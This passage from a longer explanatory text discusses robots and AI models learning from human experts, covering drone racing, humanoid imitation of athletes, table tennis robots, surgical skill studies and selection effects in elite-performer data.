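The goal of a drone race is to pass through a series of gates as fast as possible, and engineers can specify it without inferring it from a pilot. Crashes cost money but need not hurt anyone. Engineers can therefore train a racing drone by reinforcement learning, without demonstrations. In 2023, Kaufmann and colleagues at the University of Zurich described Swift, a drone trained this way that had won races against three human champions.

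The next major contests took place in Abu Dhabi. ADMO's *A2RL X DCL Autonomous Drone Championship advances global expertise in AI drone* reports that 14 teams entered a championship there in April 2025, and that the human competitors were finalists from a professional drone league. A drone from MAVLab, a group at Delft University of Technology, won the contest between AI and humans. The news site Madhyamam reports that MAVLab took three of the four titles and every team used a standard drone with the same type of onboard computer.

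DeGeurin (2026) reports in *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* that MAVLab's system, MonoRace, beat three former world champions. In *荷兰一款AI控制无人机时速达百公里*, 张佳欣 (2026) describes how it works. MonoRace finds the gates with one forward-facing camera and combines the images with motion-sensor readings and a model of the drone to estimate its position. A small neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, then sends commands directly to the motors 500 times a second.

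At its top speed of 100 kilometres an hour, the autonomous drone travels less than 6 centimetres between commands. If a human pilot takes a fifth of a second to react, their drone travels more than 5 metres in that time, so they have to anticipate each turn. Anticipation is part of what makes a human champion good, but the autonomous drone reacts so quickly that it may need less of it, and copying a champion's timing could even hold it back.

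The organizers provided the drones and the track, so MAVLab could not build a faster aircraft or choose a course that suited its software. Relying on a camera was also harder than using an external system to track the drone's position. But a race through marked gates is far simpler than most flying. An airline pilot has to consider comfort, fuel, weather and other traffic, and an engineer who wanted to replace demonstrations with a score would have to decide how much weight to give each.

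### The rematch in 2026

A human won the next championship, on 21 and 22 January 2026. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, reports that Minchan Kim of South Korea beat a drone from TII Racing in a best-of-nine final. Kim was the reigning world champion in first-person-view racing, in which pilots steer by live video from the drone. According to the news agency Bernama, the AI drone lost the last race through a single mistake, hitting a gate and failing to recover.

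The AI drones also competed against each other for the fastest lap. tbreak's *Man vs Machine* reports that TII Racing won in 12.032 seconds and MAVLab came second in 12.832. But the final against Kim tested reliability over several races as well as speed, and even the drone with the fastest lap can lose a series if it sometimes hits a gate.

Kim faced a different team's drone, so his win doesn't mean that AI racing got worse after 2025. The conditions also gave each side different advantages. DroneDJ's *Humans vs. AI drones* (2026) describes the AI drones' shared equipment as minimal, so none of them could make up for weak vision with extra sensors. Dajani, writing on the website of the institute behind TII Racing, says that Kim knew the course by heart and was waiting for the drone to make a mistake. Waiting works only against an opponent that sometimes fails to recover from its errors,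 the same weakness that Arentz tried to train out of flight clones in 1994.

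## Athletes as models for robots and as subjects of prediction

A humanoid robot can borrow an athlete's way of moving because it has similar arms and legs, whereas a racing drone gains nothing by moving like its human rivals. Athletes are harder to record than surgeons at a console because nobody can steer a humanoid by remote control through a sprint and a forehand, so engineers record the person without a robot. The recording then contains poses but not the motor commands a robot would need to reproduce them, which leaves behavioural cloning with no actions to copy. Engineers usually use motion tracking instead, in which reinforcement learning rewards the robot for staying close to the recorded movement.

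### Fitting a movement to another body

Motion tracking has three steps:

1. Software estimates the person's pose at each moment, from ordinary video or from markers on the body.
2. A second program fits each pose to the robot's body, which has different proportions and joints. Engineers call this retargeting.
3. In a simulator, reinforcement learning trains a policy to follow the fitted movement.

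A typical reward at each moment is

r = exp(−k‖q − q_ref‖²),

where *q* is the list of the robot's joint angles, *q_ref* is the list in the fitted recording and *k* sets how strict the comparison is. A perfect match earns 1. With k = 5, a robot that has one joint wrong by 6 degrees earns 0.95, one that is 29 degrees out earns 0.28, and one that is 57 degrees out earns less than 0.01. Far from the recording the reward is almost flat, so the policy gets little guidance on how to improve.

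Retargeting cannot always preserve both the player's joint angles and the position of the racket. If the robot's arm and racket are 30 centimetres shorter than the player's, copying the joint angles of a fully stretched arm puts the racket 30 centimetres short of the ball, and reaching the ball requires different angles. An engineer has to decide which to preserve, and would choose the racket's position for hitting a ball but the joint angles for a dance.

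Strength causes a different problem, because gravity is the same however small the robot is. An athlete who jumps 60 centimetres spends 0.70 seconds in the air, while a robot that jumps 15 centimetres spends only 0.35. To copy a half turn in mid-air, the robot must spin twice as fast. It may also lose its balance, since a pose that keeps a person's weight above one foot can tip over a robot that carries its weight higher or further back.

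### Ronaldo's jump and Bryant's shot

In *ASAP*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot 1.35 metres tall, to perform moves made famous by three athletes. Cristiano Ronaldo's goal celebration is a jump with a half turn, and LeBron James's "Silencer" celebration involves balancing on one leg. Kobe Bryant's fadeaway is a basketball shot taken while jumping backwards. The researchers shot their own videos, so the robot presumably learned from people imitating the stars. They don't say how many people they filmed or how good those people were as athletes.

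Jumping was hard to train because a policy that fell on landing soon learned to avoid the penalty by staying on the ground. The researchers therefore let the simulated robot stray up to 1.5 metres from the recording at first, then tightened the limit to 0.3 metres. They also started attempts at random points in the movement, so the policy could practise landing before it had learned to take off.

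The simulator's motors were not identical to the real ones, so the team ran the policy on the real robot and trained another network to alter the simulated robot's commands until it moved as the real one had. If the real legs were too weak to jump, for example, the network weakened the simulated legs. The policy then trained further in the corrected simulator. On the real robot, this cut the average position error from 61 to 50 millimetres for a kick and from 159 to 112 for the Silencer, although the correction network had not trained on the Silencer. Two robots broke during data collection. The team corrected only the ankles because correcting all 23 joints would have taken too many recordings.

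In simulation, the trained policies succeeded every time. But an attempt counted as a success if the robot's body stayed, on average, within half a metre of the recording, a distance of more than a third of the robot's height.

A celebration only has to look right, but a fadeaway is meant to get the ball over a defender and into the basket. The G1's policy received information about the robot's own body and a number between 0 and 1 for how much of the movement had passed, but nothing about a ball, a basket or a defender. Its reward would have been the same whether the shot went in or missed. Bryant could change his jump when a defender moved, but a policy trained only to copy his pose is not rewarded for doing so.

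### Tennis lessons from five amateurs

A robot that returns tennis shots needs a reward that depends on the ball. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Athletic Humanoid Tennis Skills from Imperfect Human Motion Data*, combined such a reward with five hours of recordings of five amateur players. The recording area was only 3 by 5 metres, so the players performed strokes and footwork separately instead of playing a match. The recordings therefore showed how tennis players move but not which movement suits which ball.

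The recordings were too imprecise to show how a player angles the racket at contact, and fitting them to the robot made the errors worse. So Zhang and colleagues left the racket wrist out of the imitation. They trained the rest of the body to stay stable while the simulator moved the wrist at random. A second policy then learned by reinforcement learning to select movements from the players' repertoire and control the wrist itself. It earned rewards for hitting the ball and landing it near a target, and had to stay close to movements typical of the players in similar positions.

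The researchers tested variants of the system in simulation, counting a shot as successful if it landed within 2.5 metres of the target:

| Version | Forehand | Backhand |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 96.5% | 82.1% |
| No separate control of the wrist | 82.4% | 68.9% |
| No limit on departures from the players' movements | 93.1% | 77.0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning without recordings | Failed to learn | Failed to learn |

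The recordings apparently gave the robot a starting point that it could not find by itself, and the reward supplied the precision. Removing the limit on departures lowered accuracy by only a few percentage points, but it made the robot move jerkily and use about 70% more torque on forehands.

On a real G1, the reported percentages correspond to 17 successful returns out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate between 62% and 97%. Any ball that landed in the opponent's court counted as a success, a looser standard than in simulation. The percentages correspond to 3 returns out of 14 when the researchers trained the policy without varying the ball's physics, and 5 out of 15 when they trained it without simulated sensor errors.

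Five amateurs were enough for this because the reward defined what counted as a good shot. Zhang and colleagues did not repeat the training with professionals, so their results don't show whether training on better players would have produced a better robot. *ATHLETE* (2026) requires even less from tennis players. It learns from ordinary tennis videos and general recordings of people moving around, without motion capture of anyone playing tennis.

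In August 2026, a humanoid robot made by Galbot, a company with researchers on Zhang and colleagues' team, played tennis with the former champion Zheng Jie. According to Global Times' *China's Galbot robot takes on tennis star Zheng Jie* (2026), the robot exchanged forehands and backhands with her, fell on its back while chasing a high, looping ball, and got up within seconds. Zhang and colleagues had trained their robot only to return balls to a target, and they suggest that matching professionals may require training against other players.

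### Football drills, then self-play

The robotics company Skild AI trained its general robot model, S1, to play football by having it compete against recent versions of itself in simulation, with scoring as the only objective. In *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the company says it used this method because models trained on human data are "capped at human capability". S1 accumulated 140 years of play. Skild AI does not say how many matches it simulated at once, but with 10,000, this would take about five days.

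Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports that S1 first practised dribbling and kicking in separate drills, each with its own reward and a human reference to follow. S1 then combined and adapted these skills through self-play, and began to shield the ball, tackle and dribble past defenders without a specific reward for doing so. The original AlphaGo also copied people before it played against itself.

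The demonstrators may have had little influence on S1's tactics, but they probably affected how it moves. Skild AI has not published how many demonstrators it used or how skilled they were, nor has it published a version trained without them for comparison. It has shown a real robot using the policy to play against a person but has given no match results. Its claim about a human cap is too general, because some chess models have outplayed everyone they imitated.

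A robot that plays football against people should be trained to do more than score. A foul that wins the ball helps a player score unless the simulator penalizes it, and a policy rewarded only for scoring gets no reward for avoiding injury to an opponent. Human footballers already have that restraint, but a robot would not necessarily learn it by copying their movements.

### Movement driven by muscles

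Motors move the G1's joints, whereas muscles pulling from opposite sides move a person's. Some researchers also simulate those muscles. The Kempner Institute's *AI on the Move* (2026) covers a November 2026 talk at Harvard by Alexander Mathis of the Swiss university EPFL, who traced a decade of progress in AI systems that control simulated muscles and skeletons.

These systems face an extra ambiguity because different muscle forces can produce the same pose. Suppose the biceps and triceps each act on the elbow at a distance of 4 centimetres. If the biceps pulls with 30 newtons and the triceps with 10, the net turning force is 0.8 newton-metres. It is also 0.8 if they pull with 120 and 100, but the arm is then much stiffer. A video looks the same in both cases until a ball hits the racket. A model that matches every recorded pose may therefore use its muscles quite differently from the athlete.

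In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected a map of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body and trained a network to translate the worm's signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very realistically, even though worms have no legs. The researchers call the combined model biologically meaningless and warn against treating accurate movement as evidence of an accurate model of the animal. The same caution applies to a simulated athlete whose serve looks perfect.

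### Table tennis against people

Table tennis gives a clearer measure of skill, since a robot can play full matches against people of known ability. Google DeepMind did this in *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (2024):

| Opponents | Matches the robot won | Points the robot won |
|---|---|---|
| Beginners | 100% | 72% |
| Intermediate players | 55% | 50% |
| Advanced players | 0% | 34% |

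The robot always won the first game against beginners and intermediate players. Players said afterwards that they were still getting used to it, so results from first meetings may overstate a robot's skill.

Sony AI's robot Ace reached a much higher level. Heise online's *Sony's table tennis robot beats top players* reports that in April 2025 Ace won three of five matches against elite players, whom the researchers defined as having more than ten years' experience and training about 20 hours a week. Gizmodo reports that it lost both its matches against professionals but won one game. According to AIhub's *Sony AI table tennis robot outplays elite human players* (2026), Ace returned over 75% of balls with spins of up to 450 radians per second, or about 72 turns per second.

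Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) gives the results of matches against eight professionals between February and April 2026:

| Opponent | Best world ranking | Matches Ace won | Outside umpires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagao | 195 (women) | 100% | No |
| Shiomi, February | 32 (women) | 75% | No |
| Ono | 296 (men) | 0% | No |
| Shiomi, March | 32 (women) | 100% | No |
| Okano | 179 (men) | 100% | No |
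| Kihara | 13 (women) | 100% | Yes |
| Ryuzaki | 99 (men) | 33% | Yes |
| Igarashi | 211 (men) | 50% | Yes |
| Hirano | 5 (women) | 100% | Yes |

Miu Hirano, a two-time Olympic silver medallist, estimated that Ace could reach the top ten among women and about 50th place among men. The results support her estimate for women better than her estimate for men. Ace beat all four women but lost matches to three of the four men, none of whom had ever ranked higher than 99th. Every opponent was playing Ace for the first time, except Shiomi in her March match. She did worse the second time, but Sony AI was still improving the robot, so her results can't show how quickly people adapt to it.

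Ace learned its rallies by reinforcement learning in simulation, not by copying anyone's strokes, and professionals contributed mainly as opponents. After the 2025 matches, Sony AI added shots from those matches and from later sessions with professionals to the situations in which Ace trained. As in DAgger, the new data came from situations the robot had met in play, but the players supplied difficult balls rather than the correct returns. Sony AI also enlarged the network, fitted stronger motors and improved the simulator, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the professionals' shots.

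A new reward encouraged Ace to move early to where it would meet the ball. Hirano noticed that it got into position, stopped and then hit the ball, which made its shots hard to predict. She associates this with top players, saying that "the stronger the player, the less busy they look". Ace seems to have learned this from its reward, without a human example. It still could not match the professionals' heaviest spin.

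### Human style at the robot games

Other teams want robots to play table tennis like people. Table tennis debuted at the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Ping Luo, who leads the University of Hong Kong's team, told the *Beijing News* (2026) that his group had recorded over 100 hours of coaches and professional players (*对打几十拍，机器人练成了乒乓球能手*). He said the team's robot moved its feet and used a wider range of strokes, while some rivals' robots barely moved their legs.

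The Hong Kong team lost the final 2–0 to a joint team from Peking University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, as Zhang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots take on table tennis challenge at WHRG*. All the teams used the same model of robot, which makes the comparison fairer than most. But the finalists differed in much more than their human data, and one match isn't enough to tell whether human-like strokes helped or hurt.

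At the opening ceremony, the Olympic champion Ding Ning exchanged 20 shots with a humanoid. Luo said that she was feeding it balls to prolong the rally, but that they went much further to each side than those his team's system had trained on. He said he was surprised to see the robot stride across to reach them. Global Times' *Chinese robot rallies with Olympic champion Ding Ning* (2026) reports that ten cameras around the table tracked the play; the robots could not see the ball themselves. Ace also relied on external cameras, as did Zhang and colleagues' tennis robot, so none of these robots had to watch the ball while moving, the way a human player must.

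### Predicting injury and performance from one squad

Clubs can also use data on athletes to predict who will get injured or play well. A prediction model is more like a skill assessment model than a robot's policy, because it has to work on players it wasn't trained on. Because professional squads are small, a model can easily learn patterns that exist in only one of them.

If five players in a squad of 25 injure a hamstring during a season, the club might look for a measurement that separates them from the rest. A measurement unrelated to injury has about a 4% chance of appearing to distinguish the injured player from the uninjured one in at least 80% of pairs. If the club tries 50 such measurements, the chance that at least one looks that good is almost 90%. On another team, the same measurement would be right in about half of all pairs.

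Weekly measurements make the dataset look larger without adding people. Forty weeks of data on 25 players give 1,000 records, but if records from the same player have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the effective sample size is about 49. The number of injuries is still five. If the club tests the model on randomly held-out weeks, the model can score well by recognizing the players who are often hurt, much as a skill assessment model can recognize surgeons. That may be useful if the club only wants to monitor its current players. To assess a new signing, or to buy a model from another team, it needs a test on players whose data the developers did not use.

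Even a model that works on new players can give too many false alarms. Suppose a season has 1,000 player-weeks, five of them with an injury, and the model flags 80% of the injury weeks and 20% of the others. It would catch four of the five injuries but raise 199 false alarms, so only about 2% of its warnings would be right. Acting on the warnings would also change the data. If a coach rests a player who would otherwise have been injured, the player stays healthy and the warning looks like a false alarm.

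Predicting performance among elite athletes has another difficulty, which is that selection has already removed most of the variation. If a fitness test has a correlation of *r* with performance among players in general, and its scores vary only *u* times as much among professionals, the expected correlation among professionals is

ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²),

assuming a linear relationship with equal scatter throughout and selection based on the test. With r = 0.6 and u = 0.3, it falls to 0.22. Fitness matters as much as before, but nearly all the professionals have enough of it. A model trained only on them could easily miss its importance, and a youth academy that used the model to choose players might overlook a quality that every professional in the data needed to get there.

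## What studies of human experts say about the data

Researchers who train skill models often give every experienced surgeon the same label, although fully qualified surgeons can get very different results. Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues (2013), in *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery*, asked 20 Michigan surgeons to each submit one typical video of a gastric bypass, an operation for severe obesity. At least ten other surgeons rated each video from 1 to 5 without knowing who was operating. The researchers then compared the ratings with results from a registry of 10,343 patients, adjusting for patients' risk.

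The surgeons' average ratings ranged from 2.6 to 4.8. The table compares the five lowest-rated surgeons with the five highest-rated:

| Result | Lowest-rated | Highest-rated |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with complications | 14.5% | 5.2% |
| Deaths | 0.26% | 0.05% |
| Repeat operations | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Readmissions | 6.3% | 2.7% |
| Average length of operation | 137 minutes | 98 minutes |

The surgeons chose their own videos, so the weaker ones could have sent in an unusually good performance. Even so, the lowest-rated surgeons had almost three times the complication rate of the highest-rated.

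The study does not show how much of this difference came from the surgeons' technique. *The Impact of Hospital Volume on Bariatric Surgery Safety* reports that surgeons with low ratings performed about 53 gastric bypasses a year, while those with high ratings performed about 157. A surgeon who operates that often may also have a more practised team.

### Other operations and other results

Several later studies also linked surgeons' skill to complication rates. *Evolution of the digital operating room* cites a 2020 study of 17 surgeons in which skill accounted for over 25% of the variation in complication rates. *Video-based tools for surgical quality assessment of technical skills in laparoscopic procedures*, a systematic review, includes a study of 171 bowel operations. Surgeons whose videos failed a skill assessment had complications after 25% of their operations, compared with 8.7% for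 surgeons who passed.

Wang, Wilder and colleagues (2024), in *Surgeon Skill and Perioperative Outcomes in Robot-Assisted Partial Nephrectomy*, studied ten surgeons who removed kidney tumours. For each extra point on a five-point skill scale, operations were 8.2 percentage points less likely to leave cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. But they were 9.4 percentage points more likely to involve cutting off the kidney's blood supply for more than 30 minutes, perhaps because better surgeons receive harder cases. The margins of error are surprisingly narrow for ten surgeons. The analysis may have counted each of the 569 patients as separate evidence about skill, which would make the results look more certain than they are.

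High skill ratings do not predict every good result. Scally, Varban and colleagues (2016) studied longer-term results of gastric bypass in *Video Ratings of Surgical Skill and Late Outcomes of Bariatric Surgery*, and the systematic review reports no significant link between skill and weight loss or patient satisfaction. Ratings for one operation also may not predict results in another. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* reports that surgeons rated highest for gastric bypass had a complication rate of 5.7% in sleeve gastrectomy, which removes part of the stomach, compared with 5.5% for those rated lowest. Skill may matter more in gastric bypass because the operation involves joining the bowel to the stomach.

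*Evaluating the Effect of Surgical Skill on Outcomes for Laparoscopic Sleeve Gastrectomy* used ratings of surgeons performing sleeve gastrectomy itself. Skill had no significant effect on overall complications, although the top-rated surgeons' patients had less bleeding and fewer repeat operations. These surgeons also used different methods. For example, 83% reinforced the staple line that closes the stomach, while none in the comparison group did. Some of their advantage may therefore have come from a choice that a less skilled surgeon, or a robot, could easily copy.

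In *Manual Video-Based Skill Assessment Does Not Predict Postoperative Outcomes*, Favazza, Rubinov and colleagues (2026) found no link between skill scores and postoperative outcomes in 164 robotic operations on organs such as the stomach, liver and pancreas. But the scores hardly varied, with a standard deviation of 0.86 on a scale from 5 to 25, so the study had little chance of detecting a link. The analysis also adjusted for the length of the operation, which would hide part of the benefit of skill if skilled surgeons have fewer complications partly because they finish sooner.

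These studies suggest that engineers should choose demonstrators by their ratings on the specific operation the robot will perform, backed by their patients' results where possible. Mandlekar and colleagues tested part of this idea with simulated robots, which usually learned more from one experienced operator than from a group of mixed ability. It is still an inference that a robot trained by Michigan's highest-rated surgeons would cause fewer complications than one trained by the lowest-rated.

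### Individual technique and common principles

Equally skilled people can also move differently. Horst, Janssen and colleagues (2020), in *Can Individual Movement Characteristics Across Different Throwing Disciplines Be Identified*, define a movement pattern as individual if it is unique to one person and persists over time. Persistence is hard to test in athletes because training changes how they move. The researchers therefore analysed seven elite decathletes throwing the shot, discus and javelin to separate each athlete's style from the demands of the event.

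Machine learning programs generally identify people from their movements with high accuracy, according to *Isolating the Unique and Generic Movement Characteristics of Highly Trained Runners*. Some features are much more useful for this than others, and the paper proposes that every runner combines unique features with generic ones that many runners share. But a feature that identifies a runner need not make the runner faster, since it may reflect only leg length or an old injury.

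Some researchers in sports biomechanics argue that no single technique is best for everyone, because the best movement depends on the athlete's body. Putting the shot is a simple example. Ignoring air resistance and the height of the hand, a shot released at speed *v* and angle θ travels

v² sin(2θ) / g,

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose two athletes can both release the shot at 14 metres per second at an angle of 35 degrees, which sends it 18.8 metres. At 42 degrees, one loses 1% of that speed and the other, whose shoulders are weaker, loses 5%. The steeper throw goes 19.5 metres for the first athlete but only 17.9 for the second. Each would do worse by copying the other's best angle.

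The example also supports the case for common principles, since the same equation applies to both athletes. They differ only in how much speed they lose at a steeper angle. A robot with its own arms and motors would have a different best angle from either athlete. It could find that angle from the equation and a few trial throws, but not by copying either athlete's movement.

In *Analysis of the Structure of Surgical Activity* (2016), Vedula, Malpani and colleagues broke down 135 knots tied by 18 surgeons into individual gestures and found that experts used fewer gestures than novices. Economy of movement may therefore be a principle that experts share, even if two experts save movements in different ways. But a robot rewarded for using few gestures could save one by skipping a check.

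Experiments have confirmed that chess models can identify players by the individual style of their moves, and that a policy that averages different styles can fail at a task every demonstrator could do. The experiments on averaging used simulated robot arms and ordinary operators, so we can only infer that the styles of elite surgeons or athletes differ enough to cause the same failure.

### What experts leave out when they explain

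A surgeon might tell a trainee to clip the duct without mentioning the need to check that the tube is the duct. Experienced people do many things automatically, and some of their decisions can't be seen by watching them. Researchers try to recover this knowledge through cognitive task analysis, which usually involves structured interviews. *Development and application of a multi-modal task analysis to support intelligent tutoring* describes its purpose as capturing decisions that an observer cannot see, along with the concepts behind them.

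Surgical societies now use expert interviews to design skill assessments. The *Joint EAES-SAGES framework for developing procedure-specific surgical quality assessment tools* recommends interviewing experts, typically more than 15, about each step of an operation. Interviewers prompt them for missing information and ask about errors they have made or seen, the hardest parts of the operation and common reasons for operating again. The process should take about three to six months, which suggests that getting a complete account takes considerable work.

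Interviewing more experts helps if they forget different things. If each surgeon has an independent 50% chance of mentioning a particular check, the chance that all 15 surgeons omit it is about 1 in 33,000. But if the check has become so automatic that each has only a 5% chance of mentioning it, that chance rises to 46%. In that case, asking surgeons directly about errors may work better than interviewing more of them, because a surgeon who has seen someone cut the wrong tube is likely to remember why the check matters.

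Better explanations can help human learners. *Cognitive training for the prevention of skill decay* cites a study of hip replacement in which training based on cognitive task analysis led to shorter procedures and fewer errors. None of these works measures what share of the steps surgeons leave out, so they give a reason for concern but don't show how large the problem is.

The effect of an expert's omissions on an AI system would depend on the system's training data. A policy cloned from a surgeon's movements can reproduce a step the surgeon never mentions, but a model trained on commentary would lack that step unless another source included it. SRT-H, the gallbladder robot, is also exposed to omissions because its high-level policy chooses from a fixed list of instructions. If the surgeons who agreed on the steps had forgotten one, the robot would have no instruction for it.

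Movement recordings can also miss a surgeon's decision that it is safe to continue, because the instruments may keep moving while the surgeon decides. Only an explanation or a recording of a difficult case could show what would have made the surgeon stop.

These consequences are mostly inferred. The closest test is TWIX, which had mixed results. Experts marked the important video frames for a model that rates surgeons' skill, but marking a frame is much easier than explaining a decision, and the model did not perform surgery itself.

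### What selection does to a correlation

When every expert in a dataset has passed the same selection, it can be hard to tell which of their qualities matter. Statisticians call this problem range restriction. In the earlier example of professional athletes, it lowered the correlation between fitness and performance from 0.6 to 0.22.

That formula follows from splitting the variance in performance into the part that fitness accounts for and the rest. If fitness and performance are each scaled to have a variance of 1, and their correlation is *r*, the first part is r² and the second is 1 − r². Selecting people whose fitness has a standard deviation only *u* times as large reduces the first part to r²u² but leaves the second unchanged. Fitness then accounts for r²u² / (1 − r² + r²u²) of the variance, and the square root of that share is the new correlation. With r = 0.6 and u = 0.3, the share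 falls from 36% to about 5%.

A *u* of 0.3 is realistic for an elite group, since *u* is 0.31 when a quality follows a bell curve and only the top 1% of people get in. The textbook chapter *Direct Selection* shows the effect in data from two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT. Scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.66 among all the students, but 0.43 among those with SAT scores above 1200. SAT scores in that smaller group varied about half as much as in the whole group, and the formula predicts a correlation of 0.41 for that difference in spread.

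Range restriction may explain some surprising findings about experts. Kell and Wai (2019), in *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, point out that height has almost no correlation with performance among professional basketball players, and sometimes a negative one. Height still matters in basketball, which is why nearly all professionals are tall.

Practice is a more disputed case. Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald (2020), in *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?*, report that practice designed to improve performance explained 20% of the differences in sporting performance overall, but only 1% among elite athletes. If the elite were the top 1% of performers, the formula would predict a fall from 20% to about 2% from selection alone. The finding is therefore weak evidence that practice stops mattering at the top, but it does count against the claim by the psychologist Anders Ericsson and colleagues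 that differences among elite performers are closely related to how much they have practised.

Kell and Wai add that a sample of experts can contain too few of the very best. They recommend studying champions alongside ordinary professionals to find out what distinguishes the champions. The same advice would suit someone building a skill assessment model, because they need examples of the differences the model is supposed to detect.

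Range restriction should do less harm to a cloned policy than to a rating model. If every surgeon in a dataset keeps the instrument tips in view, a rating model can't learn from that data that this matters, and may give a high score to a trainee who doesn't do it. A robot trained to copy the surgeons may still keep the tips in view, because every demonstration does. Inverse reinforcement learning falls in between, since the result depends on whether the method infers that the shared behaviour is part of the goal.

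In a small suturing experiment by Hu and colleagues, networks trained on the best performances did less well on weaker ones, which fits the prediction for rating models. Hu and colleagues did not train a robot on the same recordings, so the contrast with cloned policies is an inference.

### Chess records with and without the weaker players

Chess shows how an elite-only dataset can give a misleading picture of how people develop. *Restricting range restricts conclusions* (Vaci, Gula and Bilalić, 2014) compared the International Chess Federation (FIDE) and German Chess Federation databases, each covering about 120,000 players. FIDE originally recorded only players rated above 2200 and later lowered its limit, while the German database included members from the start of their competitive careers.

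In the FIDE data, players seemed to start at about age 10 with a rating of 1900 and then improve slowly. The German players started as novices and improved much faster. FIDE players also declined faster in later life, even after the researchers put the ratings in each database on a common scale.

A model trained to predict players' progress from the FIDE data could therefore wrongly learn that beginners improve slowly, because the data leaves out the period when they improve fastest. The data also omits people who gave up before reaching FIDE's limit. The comparison tests the records, not an AI model, but any model fitted to those records would have the same information missing.

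### The best juniors and the best adults

*Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance* (Güllich, Barth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed evidence on 34,839 leading adult performers in fields including sport, chess, science and music. It found that the best young performers and the best adults are mostly different people, so data on prodigies may be a poor guide to how people reach the top.

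In sport, 82% of athletes who competed internationally as juniors did not do so as adults, and 72% of adult internationals had not competed at that level as juniors. If there are 100 junior internationals, 18 of them also compete internationally as adults. Those 18 are the remaining 28% of adult internationals, so the adult group has about 64 members. The two groups together contain about 146 people, and 18 of them, or 12%, belong to both.

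Early success is still a good sign. The odds of reaching senior championships are about 49 times as high for athletes who compete internationally as juniors as for other young athletes. But more than 99% of young athletes never compete internationally as juniors, so they produce most of the athletes who compete internationally as adults.

World-class adult athletes started their main sport later than national-class athletes, practised it less and improved more slowly at first. On average, they also spent nine years of their youth practising two other sports. The best juniors, by contrast, specialized earlier than other juniors and practised their main sport more. Like the world-class athletes, Nobel laureates did more work outside their own field than winners of national awards. There is thin evidence of the same pattern in chess, where the 15 players who reached the world's top three were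 rated 62 points lower at age 14 than the nine who peaked between fourth and tenth.

According to Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), Michel Nivard objected to the conclusion that early specialization holds people back, because selection can turn a positive relationship in the population into a negative one among the elite. *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this objection with simulations and data from chess and athletics.

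Dice can illustrate how the reversal can happen. One die stands for a person's early performance and another for their adult performance, and only people whose two rolls add up to at least 10 are included. Someone with an early roll of 4 must have rolled a 6 as an adult, while someone with an early roll of 6 could have rolled a 4, 5 or 6. The correlation in this group is −0.5, although the two rolls are independent.

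Selecting people only on adult performance would not produce this reversal. If average early performance rose with each adult level, it would still rise across the top levels after the lower ones were removed. Nivard's explanation therefore works only if early performance also affects who stays in the sample. That could easily happen if coaches drop slow starters unless they show exceptional promise. The remaining slow starters would then do unusually well as adults, even though starting slowly had not helped them.

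The safest inference for AI is that a model trained to recognize top juniors would learn mostly from people who will not be top adults, so a club should test it against adult results before using it to choose players. A robot that copies an adult champion's strokes does not need data on how the champion trained.

The athletes' varied practice resembles the broad training that helps some robots, but this is weak evidence that the causes are the same. The evidence for robots is more direct, because Nelson and colleagues and Shi and colleagues could compare training datasets, while studies of athletes depend on which athletes stayed in their sport.
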